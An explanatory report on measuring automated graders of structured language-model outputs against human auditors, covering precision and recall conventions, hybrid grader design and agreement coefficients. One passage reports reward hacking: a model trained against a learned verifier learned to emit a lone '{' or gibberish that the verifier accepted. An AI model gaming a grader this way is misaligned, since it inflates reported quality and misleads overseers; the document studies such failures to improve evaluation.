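# Automated graders of structured reasoning compared with human auditors, and how to report precision and recall for each label

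## What is being graded, and what do precision and recall mean here?

Automated grading of structured reasoning uses software to find errors in answers that language models write in a fixed, machine-readable form. Each answer is a record, a set of named fields that hold the facts the model took from its sources, the steps it followed, any calculations and a verdict. A grader attaches labels to the record, such as "calculation error" or "unsupported claim". The grader may be a fixed program, a second language model or a hybrid of the two. Developers use the labels to score benchmarks, to reward models during training and to document how accurate a system is. In each case the labels substitute for the judgment of a human auditor, who reads records under written instructions. How often the grader and the auditor would agree has to be measured, and most studies report it as two numbers, precision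 and recall.

### One record and four ways to check it

In the invented record below, a bank gives a model a loan application, the applicant's payslips, a bank statement and the lending policy, and asks whether to approve the loan.

```json
{
  "facts": {
    "gross_monthly_income": 4200,
    "existing_monthly_debt": 900,
    "new_monthly_instalment": 360,
    "employment": "permanent"
  },
  "rule": "Policy 7: approve if employment is permanent and total monthly debt is at most 40% of gross monthly income",
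  "calculations": {
    "total_monthly_debt": "900 + 360 = 1260",
    "debt_to_income": "1260 / 4200 = 0.30"
  },
  "verdict": "approve"
}
```

Suppose all three amounts match the documents, but the documents don't include the type of employment contract. The model has added "permanent" without a source.

A schema check tests whether the required fields are present, have the right type and hold permitted values, and this record passes. It also passes recomputation, which repeats the sums from the record's own inputs. It would pass even if the model had misread an income of 2,400 on the payslips as 4,200. A model judge, which is a language model instructed to compare each fact with the documents, could flag "permanent" as unsupported or accept it because it sounds plausible. A human auditor could flag the same word and also decide whether Policy 7 covers this kind of loan.

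Passing a schema check is weak evidence that the contents are right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data into set formats. The models kept to the format almost every time, yet the best of them got only 83.0% of the values exactly right on text, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting recordings. Every model received the scans and recordings as transcripts, so the models' own image or speech recognition cannot explain the drop. Some of the shortfall is only wording, because exact matching gives "United States" a zero where the key has "American". But in one example, a model wrote "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist", which is the same fault as in the loan record, and every schema validator accepted it.

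The verdict in the loan record may still be correct despite the fault. If the applicant really has a permanent contract, "approve" is correct and a grader that checks only verdicts finds nothing wrong. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in software security. Models reported on C and C++ code in a record of four blocks: the variables and memory operations in scope, a trace of how each variable changes state, an audit of safety properties, and a verdict. In the opening example, a model correctly reports that a function uses memory after releasing it, but picks the wrong line because it relied on an outdated comment about what another function does. Rule-based checks flagged faulty state changes in 39% of records with a correct verdict and in 39% of records with an incorrect one. None of the six checks compared differed by more than five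 percentage points between the two groups. The flags come from a program, so how many records are flagged depends on how strict the program is, but strictness would not easily explain the lack of a gap between the groups.

The same study shows why an error count means little without something to compare it with. Hu and colleagues asked three model judges to list, in their own words, whatever was wrong with the same 3,000 records. One judge reported 421 unsupported claims, another 874 and the third 2,972.

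### The two-by-two table

To decide which judge to believe, an evaluator needs reference labels, which count as correct when scoring a grader. These are usually labels that people have agreed on. For any one label, each record then falls into one of four cells.

In a hypothetical example, a grader has returned a usable yes or no on 9,800 records for the label "unsupported claim". A record has this label if at least one of its claims lacks support.

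| | Reference: unsupported claim | Reference: no unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the record | 640 (true positives) | 160 (false positives) | 800 |
| Grader passes the record | 180 (false negatives) | 8,820 (true negatives) | 9,000 |
| Total | 820 | 8,980 | 9,800 |

The loan record belongs in the left-hand column. Four ratios describe the table:

- Precision is the share of flagged records that truly have the label: 640 / 800 = 0.80.
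- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of records with the label that the grader flagged: 640 / 820 = 0.78.
- Specificity is the share of records without the label that the grader passed: 8,820 / 8,980 = 0.98.
- Prevalence is the share of all records that truly have the label: 820 / 9,800 = 0.084.

So one flag in five is a false alarm, and rather more than one unsupported claim in five gets past the grader. Neither precision nor recall makes any use of the 8,820 true negatives, a blind spot that Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, counts among the main faults of the pair. Ten times as many clean records correctly passed would leave both figures where they are. Overall accuracy does use that cell, and here it flatters the grader. The grader is right on 96.5% of records, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on 91.6%. (Chance-corrected agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, exists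 partly to deal with this.)

Precision also moves with prevalence. Recall and specificity each use a single column of the table, so the balance between the columns does not affect them. Precision mixes the two:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

*How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives a standard illustration from medical testing, using a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If half the population has the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but if 5% has it, only 19% are. The loan grader's precision also falls when errors are rare. On 9,800 records of which only 1% contain an unsupported claim, it would catch about 76 of the 98 errors and raise about 173 false alarms, for a precision of 0.31.

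*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes. That seems less safe for graders, because the material they grade keeps changing. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers wrongly reject a larger share of correct answers when stronger models produce them. A recall figure therefore applies to records like those it was measured on, and may not hold for later ones.

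Some papers report precision and recall for the model that writes the records, not for the grader. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, treat each key and value a model extracts as a classification, so an invented key is a false positive for the model. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) similarly counts a diagnosis that the patient's data do not support against a clinical tool's precision. In this usage, "permanent" is a false positive for the loan model, but if the grader flags it, it is a true positive for the grader. From here on, precision and recall describe the grader.

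### Which class is positive?

The table above treats "error present" as the positive class. As Powers notes, there is in principle nothing special about the positive case, and swapping the classes exchanges recall and specificity.

Studies of graders differ on whether "positive" means a correct answer or an error. Studies of answer checking compare a model's final answer with a known one and mostly treat "correct" as positive. Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86% for rule-based checkers, meaning that the checkers marked 14% of correct responses as incorrect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, likewise defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response. Studies of error auditing instead treat an error as positive. Hu and colleagues define recall as the share of deliberately planted errors that a check flags. In *Two Truths and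 A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) tested models as reviewers of engineering requirements and also counted a quality problem as positive. The best Anthropic model they tested found a median of 47% of the issues that experts had identified.

The same grading mistake counts differently in the two kinds of study. In an example from Gupta and Joshi, the answer key has "1/2", a model answers "0.5", and a checker that compares strings marks the answer wrong. In an answer-checking study, this is a false negative because the checker missed a correct answer, and it lowers recall. In an error-auditing study, it is a false positive because the checker reported an error that does not exist, and it lowers precision.

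Applied to the 9,800 loan records, the two conventions give very different headlines:

| | Records | "Error present" is positive | "Correct" is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error flagged | 640 | True positive | True negative |
| Clean record flagged | 160 | False positive | False negative |
| Error missed | 180 | False negative | False positive |
| Clean record passed | 8,820 | True negative | True positive |
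| Precision | | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Recall | | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | | 0.98 | 0.78 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this grader as having 98% precision and 98% recall, even though it misses 180 of 820 errors. The precision of over 99% that Huang and colleagues measured for rule-based checkers is also easy to misread. It means that an answer the rules accept is almost certainly right, but it does not give the share of wrong answers that the rules catch.

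When "correct" is the positive class, prevalence is the accuracy of the model under test. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses the solver's accuracy in its formula for a verifier's precision, where the formula above has prevalence. A checker with fixed error rates therefore has higher precision when it grades a stronger model.

Some authors name the errors directly, so readers don't need to know which class was positive. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports "false accepts" and "false rejects". Its verifier accepted 2 of 752 invalid structured outputs and rejected none of 376 valid ones.

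Those names still don't define "valid". Gupta and Joshi point out that if the target is sound reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive for a grader that checks only answers. The loan record is an example if the applicant does have a permanent contract, because a grader of verdicts should accept it but a grader of reasoning should not. A precision figure alone doesn't show which class is positive or what "valid" means, so this report states the positive class for every study from here on.

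### Where the labels go

In benchmarks, a false reject lowers a model's score and a false accept raises it. SWE-bench uses automated tests to judge models' repairs to real software problems. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening led to a cleaned set of 500 tasks, but a year later 26 of those still had tests that accepted wrong repairs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method of extracting the final answer can by itself shift scores on MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems, by up to 10 points.

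Precision and recall on a fixed test set measure a grader's errors only on the answers in that set. A model rewarded for every accepted answer during training will drift towards whatever the grader accepts, which can include wrong answers unlike any in the test set. Huang and colleagues trained a small verifier further on labelled examples, which raised its precision on a fixed test set from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, with "correct" as positive. They then used it, behind a rule-based check, to reward a model during training. After about 450 rounds, the rewards rose sharply but the real quality of the answers did not. The model had learned to output a lone "{" or long runs of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. Training with the original verifier, which had lower precision and recall, did not collapse in this way.

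Compliance is the newest use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page lists the systems that the European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as the invented loan model does. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for a high-risk system must declare its levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics. The duty applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The article prescribes no particular metric, and a provider who measures accuracy with an automated grader includes the grader's errors in the declared figure. With the grader above, that provider would declare unsupported claims in 8.2% of records, when the true figure is 8.4%. The two figures are close only because 160 false alarms nearly cancel 180 misses, so a bank could not use the declared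 figure to identify which loans to review again.

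## How does a hybrid grader combine its checks into a label?

A hybrid grader uses fixed programs to check the parts of a record that a program can settle, and a model judge to check the rest. It then combines the results into one label. How it combines them matters as much as the quality of each check, because the same checks can produce a grader that misses many errors or one that raises many false alarms.

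### The loan record, stage by stage

The table takes the loan record through a typical sequence of checks. The documents still do not include the type of employment contract.

| Stage | Result for the loan record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | The text is valid JSON: pass | Everything about the content |
| Schema check | All fields are present, amounts are numbers and "permanent" is a permitted value: pass | Whether any value is true |
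| Recomputation | 900 + 360 = 1260, and 1260 / 4200 = 0.30: pass | Whether 900, 360 and 4200 are the right inputs |
| Cross-field consistency | The sums use the amounts listed under "facts", and the verdict follows from Policy 7 as quoted: pass | Whether the facts match the documents |
| Model judgment | The documents do not support "permanent": flag, if the judge notices | Whether the judge is right |
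| Final label | "Unsupported claim" | Whatever the earlier stages left open |

Only the model judge can find this fault. If it accepts "permanent", the grader gives the record no error label, and the four earlier passes don't show whether the word is correct.

Parsing fails when the text is not valid JSON, for instance because the model declined to answer or reached its output limit. OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs*, which covers a feature that forces a model's output to fit a schema, lists both as cases developers must still handle. Such a record contains no reasoning to grade, so calling it a reasoning error confuses a format failure with faulty reasoning. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) classifies failed calls, unreadable output and wrong content separately. Singh and colleagues instead set every content score to zero when a record fails to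 parse or breaks the schema, so their accuracy figures also count format failures.

*JSON Schema*, a working draft of the standard (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), requires the result of a schema check to depend only on the schema and the record, so a validator cannot consult the payslips. A schema can declare that a text field holds a date, but under the draft's default settings validators don't test this, so "next Tuesday" can pass.

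A strict schema can also encourage the fault in the loan record. OpenAI's feature requires the model to fill every field, and the guide warns that a model may invent values when the input doesn't suit the schema. If the loan schema allowed only "permanent" and "temporary", the model would have no valid way to report that the documents don't include this information. Allowing an empty value (null), the guide's workaround for optional fields, would let the model report this.

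Recomputation needs a rule about rounding. If the total monthly debt were 1,265, the ratio would be 0.3012, and a program that required exact equality would report "0.30" as a calculation error. The consistency check would catch a sum that used 90 instead of 900, or a verdict of "reject" on these facts. But it requires someone to write Policy 7 as code, and it would pass a record in which every document was misread, as long as the misreadings were consistent throughout.

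The model judge handles the remaining checks. How many remain depends on the sources as well as the record. If the payslips were database entries instead of scans, a program could compare the income.

### How much is a valid schema worth?

In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) used restaurant orders to test how often valid records are right. Four open models turned 300 customer requests into JSON orders from a seven-item menu, and a fixed program compared each order with a hand-coded answer. When the provider enforced the schema, every order was valid, but Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, got only 2.0% of them completely right. GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest, got 81.3% right with the schema enforced and 83.0% when Li only described it in the prompt, a difference that chance could easily produce.

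The wrong orders pass validation. When asked for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", Qwen3-30B ordered two with avocado. Another customer wanted no dairy but asked for cheese sauce on the fries, and got the cheese sauce when the order should have been refused.

Li's scoring is strict enough to count an order as wrong if it omits a default size, which partly explains the 2.0%. But Gemma also does poorly on the simpler question of whether to accept an order, reject it or ask for clarification, choosing correctly in 61.0% of cases. A program that accepted every order would score 60%, because six of the ten equally sized categories of request call for acceptance. The menu is small and the requests are synthetic, so none of these rates would carry over to a real restaurant.

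A schema check used as a grader, with "correct" as the positive class, would accept all of these orders. Its recall would be 100%, its specificity would be zero, and its precision would equal the accuracy of the model under test, which was 2% for Gemma and 81% for GPT-OSS. The check almost never fails once a provider enforces the schema, so it cannot help separate right records from wrong ones.

Enforcing a schema can even make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid whether Ray enforced the schema or only asked for JSON in the prompt, but enforcement lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the extra errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A calendar would accept that entry, and a system that retries only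 on invalid output would not retry.

The effect doesn't seem to be general. One of the three small models in Ray's main test became more accurate under enforcement, and Li found no significant loss in any of the four ordering models. The recurring finding is that validity and correctness can change independently, which is why Ray recommends reporting the share of records that are valid but wrong.

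That share varies widely by task. Shapiro and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini through six Python implementations of five business tasks and scored the valid outputs automatically. The scorer marked 642 of 1,194 valid extraction records, 370 of 609 valid answers to compliance questions, and only 9 of 737 valid summaries as less than fully correct. No human auditor has confirmed that these are errors. The threshold for fully correct was 0.99 out of 1, so a single wrong field could be enough to flag a record.

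The same strictness applies to any label on a whole record. On the benchmark of Singh and colleagues, the top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, got 79.8% of individual values right, yet only 46.9% of its records were right in every field. (Both averages give extra weight to complex schemas.)

### Giving rejected answers a second chance

In the hybrid mathematics verifier of Huang and colleagues, a program compares final answers with a key, and a model judge rechecks only the answers that the program did not accept. This design suits cases where both checks test the same thing, here whether the answer is correct, and the program is more reliable when it accepts an answer than when it rejects one.

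Take "correct" as the positive class. Let r1 be the program's recall and f1 its false-accept rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it accepts (one minus specificity). Let r2 and f2 be the judge's rates on the leftover answers, meaning those that the program did not accept. A correct answer can get through in two ways. The program accepts it, with probability r1, or the program turns it down and the judge accepts it, with probability (1 − r1) × r2. Wrong answers have the same two routes, so:

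recall = r1 + (1 − r1) × r2

false-accept rate = f1 + (1 − f1) × f2

The judge can raise both rates but never lower them, because it has no chance to remove a wrong answer that the program accepted.

For illustration, let r1 = 0.86, r2 = 0.50, f1 = 0.01 and f2 = 0.10, and let 70% of answers be correct. For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Program accepts | 602 | 3 |
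| Judge accepts from the leftovers | 49 | about 30 |
| Neither accepts | 49 | about 267 |
| Total | 700 | 300 |

Recall rises from 0.86 to 0.93. The false-accept rate rises from 0.01 to 0.109, and precision falls from about 0.995 (602 / 605) to about 0.95 (651 / 684). The grader now accepts eleven times as many wrong answers, even though precision falls only modestly. More than a third of the answers the judge accepts are wrong, because only 98 of the 395 leftover answers are correct.

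Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how the grader is used. On a benchmark, the measured accuracy would be 60.5% with the program alone and 68.4% with the hybrid, which is much closer to the true 70%. In training, the extra false accepts may matter more, because the model can learn to exploit them.

The values of r2 and f2 have to be measured on leftover answers. A judge's usual test results cover all answers, including the many that a program could have settled. In the example, a judge might accept 581 of the 602 correct answers that the program also accepts, but only 49 of the other 98. Its recall on all correct answers would be 0.90, and using that figure in the formula would predict a combined recall of 0.986 when the true value is 0.93.

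The judge's recall on the leftovers can differ from its recall on all answers when the two checks' errors are correlated. For example, unusual notation that the program can't handle may also lead to errors by the judge. If the errors were independent, the two recalls would be equal and either could be used. When the errors are correlated, the formulas are still exact as long as r2 and f2 are measured on the leftovers. This requires a large calibration set, because labelling 1,000 answers yields only 98 on which to estimate r2.

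### Letting any stage fail the record

The loan pipeline cannot use the second-chance design because its stages look for different faults, and a record with correct arithmetic must still go to the judge. The usual alternative is to pass a record only if every stage passes it, which makes "error present" the natural positive class.

Each added stage can catch more errors, but it also gives a sound record another chance to fail. If n independent stages each raise a false alarm on a share a of sound records, the share of sound records that fail somewhere is:

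1 − (1 − a)^n

If eight independent stages each wrongly flag 2% of sound records, at least one stage will flag about 15% of them (1 − 0.98^8). Suppose 100 of 1,000 records contain an error and the stages together catch all 100. A grader that fails every flagged record would also fail about 134 of the 900 sound ones, so the precision of its "fail" label would be only 0.43.

Correlated errors among the stages reduce false alarms but also reduce recall. If all eight stages raised their false alarms on the same records, only 2% of sound records would fail. If the alarms never overlapped, 16% would, so independence is close to the worst case. Two stages that each catch half of the unsupported claims together catch 75% if their misses are independent, but only 50% if they miss the same claims. Two prompts to the same model are likely to share some misses, and a judge may share blind spots with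 the writer of the record if both are the same model.

Keeping each stage's label separate limits the effect of that stage's mistakes. For example, a false alarm about rounding lowers the precision of "calculation error" but doesn't affect "unsupported claim". A single pass or fail for the whole record combines the mistakes from every stage.

### How much of the work can programs do?

In *VeryTrace*, Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) built an all-must-pass grader for step-by-step reasoning. A model first lists the facts, assumptions and constraints from the question alone, because if it had seen the reasoning, it might leave out a constraint that the reasoning breaks. (For the loan record, the model would extract the conditions of Policy 7 before seeing the application's result.) A second call translates the reasoning into typed steps (computations, assumptions, deductions and a conclusion).

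The grader then checks that each step relies only on earlier ones, that the constraints hold, that each step is valid, and that the conclusion follows. Programs evaluate anything written as an executable expression, and a model judge handles the rest. For a deduction, the judge decides only whether the claim follows from the stated premises under the stated rule. If any check fails, the original model receives an error report and tries again, up to a limit of five rounds.

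Zhong and colleagues counted how often a program could do the checking in two of these stages:

| Task | Constraint checks done by program | Computation checks done by program |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 10.8% | 80.7% |
| Robot planning, small grid | 43.3% | 62.3% |
| Robot planning, medium grid | 40.8% | 66.0% |
| Robot planning, large grid | 35.6% | 71.2% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships in stories) | 0.8% | 2.8% |

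The same hybrid grader relies mostly on program checks when grading mathematical computation and almost entirely on a model judge when grading stories, so its error rates on one task are a poor guide to its error rates on the other.

To find out what the programs contributed, Zhong and colleagues replaced them with a model judge. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME (a difference of two problems out of 30), from 91% to 84% on medium planning grids, and from 82% to 77% on large ones. It fell by only 1.5 points on CLUTRR, where the programs played little part, and rose by one point on small grids. These figures measure the accuracy of final answers after repair, so they show that the checks are useful in a repair loop, but not how often a label is right.

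A separate, small-scale test measured the accuracy of the labels on worked solutions to school-level mathematics problems from ProcessBench, a benchmark of reasoning errors. The grader accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones. With "error present" as the positive label, its precision was 0.895 and its recall was 0.903. There is no such test for planning or for stories, where the labels would depend almost entirely on the judge.

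A bad translation can also hide a mistake or create one before any check runs. In 400 planning trials, a model rated the translations at 7.72 out of 10 on average when the grader's verdict was right and 7.55 when it was wrong. The gap is small and the ratings came from a model, so this is weak evidence about how much translation matters. Records already structured as named fields and calculations need less translation.

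### What does a failed check predict?

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, avoided translation by training a small model to write its reasoning as named steps with inputs and outputs. They then wrote rule-based checks, which they call audits, for two medical tasks. In the formula task, the model takes values from a patient's notes and puts them into an equation. In the rules task, it applies a list of scoring rules to the patient and adds up the points. For each audit, Leng and colleagues compared the accuracy of the final answers in records that failed with the accuracy in records that passed:

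| Audit | Task | Records that fail | Answers right when it fails | Answers right when it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic is exactly correct | Formulas | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |
| Result is well formatted | Formulas | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |
| Points from the rules add up | Rules | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Each rule has one evaluation step | Rules | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |

Almost half of the formula records fail the arithmetic audit, but the records that fail are right as often as the others. Rounding is probably the reason, because the audit requires exact equality while the answer key accepts any number within a tolerance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern when Leng and colleagues prompted it to write in the same format. The audit failed 47.3% of its records, with no loss of accuracy.

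The two audits of the rules task are much more informative. With wrong final answers as the positive class, the audit of the points total has a precision of 0.74, compared with a base rate of about 0.56. Its recall is about 0.27, so it misses most wrong answers. On the same basis, the arithmetic audit has a precision of 0.16, which is the share of formula answers that are wrong.

These figures measure the audit against whether the model's final answer was correct, so they are not the precision and recall of labels such as "skipped rule" or "calculation error". No human auditor marked the reasoning, and a correct answer can come from flawed steps, as in the loan record. In the paper's opening example, the model uses the wrong measurement for one rule and skips another, but its answer is still correct. An audit that rightly flagged that record would count as mistaken.

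Leng and colleagues also tried an audit that needs no hand-written rules. It estimates how typical a record's sequence of step names is among all the records, passes the most typical third, fails the least typical third and gives no label to the rest. On the formula task, with one version of the audit, 97% of the answers in the typical records were right, compared with 72% in the unusual ones. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the rules task, the typical records were right less often than the unusual ones (32% compared with 46%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

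## How far do human auditors agree, and what can serve as the reference label?

Most reference labels come from people, who don't always agree. If one auditor objects to "permanent" in the loan record and another accepts it, a grader's flag on that record is a true positive by the first auditor's labels and a false positive by the second's. An evaluator therefore has to measure how well the auditors agree, and decide which label to use as the reference, before scoring the grader.

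### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. When one labeller is the reference, this equals accuracy, so the loan grader's raw agreement is 96.5% (9,460 of 9,800 records), not far above the 91.6% of a program that never flags anything. The teaching text *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a similar example in which two observers with unrelated ratings still agree on 68% of subjects.

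Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement two labellers would reach if each kept their own flagging rate but flagged records at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. For the loan grader:

- Chance that both flag a record: (800 / 9,800) × (820 / 9,800) = 0.0068
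- Chance that both pass it: (9,000 / 9,800) × (8,980 / 9,800) = 0.8415
- Pe = 0.848
- kappa = (0.965 − 0.848) / (1 − 0.848) = 0.77

For the program that never flags anything, Po and Pe are both 0.916, so kappa is 0.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. With two labellers and a yes-or-no label, this becomes:

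alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n0 × n1)

Here n is the number of labels (two per item), n0 and n1 are the numbers of "no" and "yes" labels, and d is the number of items on which the labellers differ. In Krippendorff's example, two people judge ten items and agree on six. They give 14 zeros and 6 ones in total, so alpha is 1 − (19 × 4) / (14 × 6), or 0.095, which means their 60% agreement is hardly better than chance.

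For the loan grader, alpha is also 0.77. The two coefficients differ more in the data they can be used on. Cohen's kappa compares two labellers, while alpha works with any number of labellers and with missing labels, so it suits a team of auditors who each label only some of the records. Alpha excludes items with a single label because there is nothing to compare that label with. It can also give more weight to larger disagreements, for example on a five-point severity scale.

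### Rare labels and the dispute over kappa

A kappa of 0.77 depends on the mix of records as well as on the grader. When only 1% of records contain an unsupported claim, as in the earlier example, raw agreement rises to 98.0% but kappa falls to 0.43. Labellers who flagged records at random at these rates would agree on 96.5% of them, so agreement can exceed chance by at most 3.5 percentage points, and here it does so by only 1.5.

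Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, considers it a defect of kappa that it can be low even when raters agree on most cases. In Gwet's example, two raters sort 125 people into two categories and agree on 118 of them, or 94.4%. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, although Gwet would expect such raters to be considered highly reliable.

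Gwet's explanation is that kappa overestimates chance agreement when one category is rare. Agreement by chance requires at least one rater to be guessing, and raters guess on only some items. A guess will match the other rating about half the time. The amount of guessing is unknown, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the ratings split between the categories, on the reasoning that guesses would split evenly. This leads to a new coefficient, AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

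AC1 = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), with Pe = 2π(1 − π)

π is the share of items that get the label, averaged over the two raters. For Gwet's 125 people, AC1 is 0.94.

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, makes a practical case for using AC1 instead of kappa. Four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Kappa ranged from 0.565 to 1.000, while AC1 never fell below 0.757, which is closer to the raw agreement. Xie (2013) also argues that AC1 is the better measure.

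Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which two unrelated raters would disagree if both used the label equally often. For a given level of raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as a label becomes rarer, which is when high agreement is easiest to reach by chance. In their example, two raters each put 10% of items in the rarer category but never choose the same item, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76. Vach and Gerke also object to Gwet's finding that AC1 has less bias than kappa, because the "true" value in that comparison comes from Gwet's own model of guessing.

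De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, prefer to drop the single coefficient and report agreement separately for each answer. Let a be the number of items that both labellers flag, d the number that both pass, and b and c the two kinds of disagreement. Then:

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Positive agreement estimates how likely a second labeller is to flag an item that the first has flagged. If one labeller is the reference, positive agreement equals the other's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. De Vet and colleagues constructed two sets of 46 pairs of X-rays to show what kappa leaves out. Two rheumatologists agree on 38 pairs in each set, but kappa is 0.45 in one and 0.63 in the other. In the set with the lower kappa, positive agreement on "joint damage has progressed" is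 89% and negative agreement is 56%, so a clinician has more reason to doubt a finding of no progression.

For the loan example, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Loan grader, label on 8.4% of records | Program that never flags | Loan grader, label on 1% of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 96.5% | 91.6% | 98.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.77 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 | −0.04 | 0.43 |
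| AC1 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Positive agreement | 0.79 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Negative agreement | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Much of the dispute is about what the coefficient should measure. Gwet wants it to measure how careful the raters are, and they don't become less careful because a condition is rare. Someone who relies on error labels needs to know whether a second reader would confirm a flag, which is less likely when errors are rare. In the last column, the reference confirms only 76 of about 249 flags. AC1 seems a poor choice for that purpose, since it gives 0.91 to a program that finds nothing. Agreement on even Gwet's 125 people looks poor if the rarer category is "error present", because the raters made seven such flags between them and never agreed on one.

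Positive agreement does not correct for chance. Two labellers who each flagged 90% of records at random would score 0.90. It is safest to publish the four counts, so that readers can compute any of these measures.

Words such as "substantial" add little. They usually come from Landis and Koch's scale, which labels kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Vach and Gerke warn against using the scale for AC1, which usually gives higher values than kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning, although it counts AC1's lower sensitivity to prevalence as an advantage.

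### Labels that a fact can settle

Some labels can be checked against a fact. The sum of 900 and 360 is 1,260 whatever an auditor writes down, and an auditor who reads hundreds of records will overlook some wrong sums. Suppose 100 records contain a wrong sum, a program that recomputes the sums flags exactly those 100, and the auditor catches 90. If the auditor's labels are the reference, the program has ten false alarms and a precision of 0.90, although all its flags are correct and it is the auditor's recall that is 0.90.

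For a label like this, the recomputation can be the reference if people have checked the code and settled the rounding rule. Without a sensible rounding rule, it can wrongly fail sound records, as the exact-equality audit by Leng and colleagues probably did.

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, had both a program and a model label the same material. They built a dataset of actions by AI agents, each labelled as complying with a written policy or violating it. A policy might, for example, cap transfers at $500. On 3,311 training and development examples, the program and Claude Sonnet 5 gave these labels:

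| Program | Claude Sonnet 5: compliant | Claude Sonnet 5: violation |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1,930 | 11 |
| Violation | 180 | 915 |
| Could not decide | 146 | 129 |

Where the program reached a decision, it agreed with the model 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86. In nearly all the disagreements, the program found a violation where the model had labelled the case compliant. The program should be right about a $500 cap, unless someone encoded the policy wrongly. Shang and colleagues have not adjudicated all of these cases, so we can't tell from the counts which labeller made more mistakes.

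Other labels depend on judgment. If the payslips describe the loan applicant as "staff", one careful auditor may accept "permanent" as a fair inference and another may call it unsupported. A program cannot settle this disagreement, but more detailed instructions can by stating what counts as support. The label's meaning then depends on those instructions. For labels that are hard to define with such rules, agreement may stay low however carefully people work. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to mark themes such as "vaccine hesitancy" in community conversations, and found low to medium values of alpha, depending on the theme.

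### Making a reference label

Human auditors first need written instructions for applying the labels. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers change published "skills", packages of instructions that AI agents load for particular tasks. Each of the study's 46 labels had a definition, a description of the evidence required and a rule for deciding when it applied. An "unsupported claim" label would also need a rule for whether a reasonable inference counts as support.

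At least two auditors should label the same records without seeing each other's labels or the grader's. They should compute their agreement before discussing the labels, because discussion is meant to remove disagreements.

Even a good auditor makes a weak reference alone. Suppose auditors catch 90% of the 820 loan records that contain an unsupported claim and wrongly flag 1% of the clean ones. A perfect grader scored against one such auditor would appear to have a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.89. If the auditors' errors are independent, any two auditors would agree with a kappa of about 0.79.

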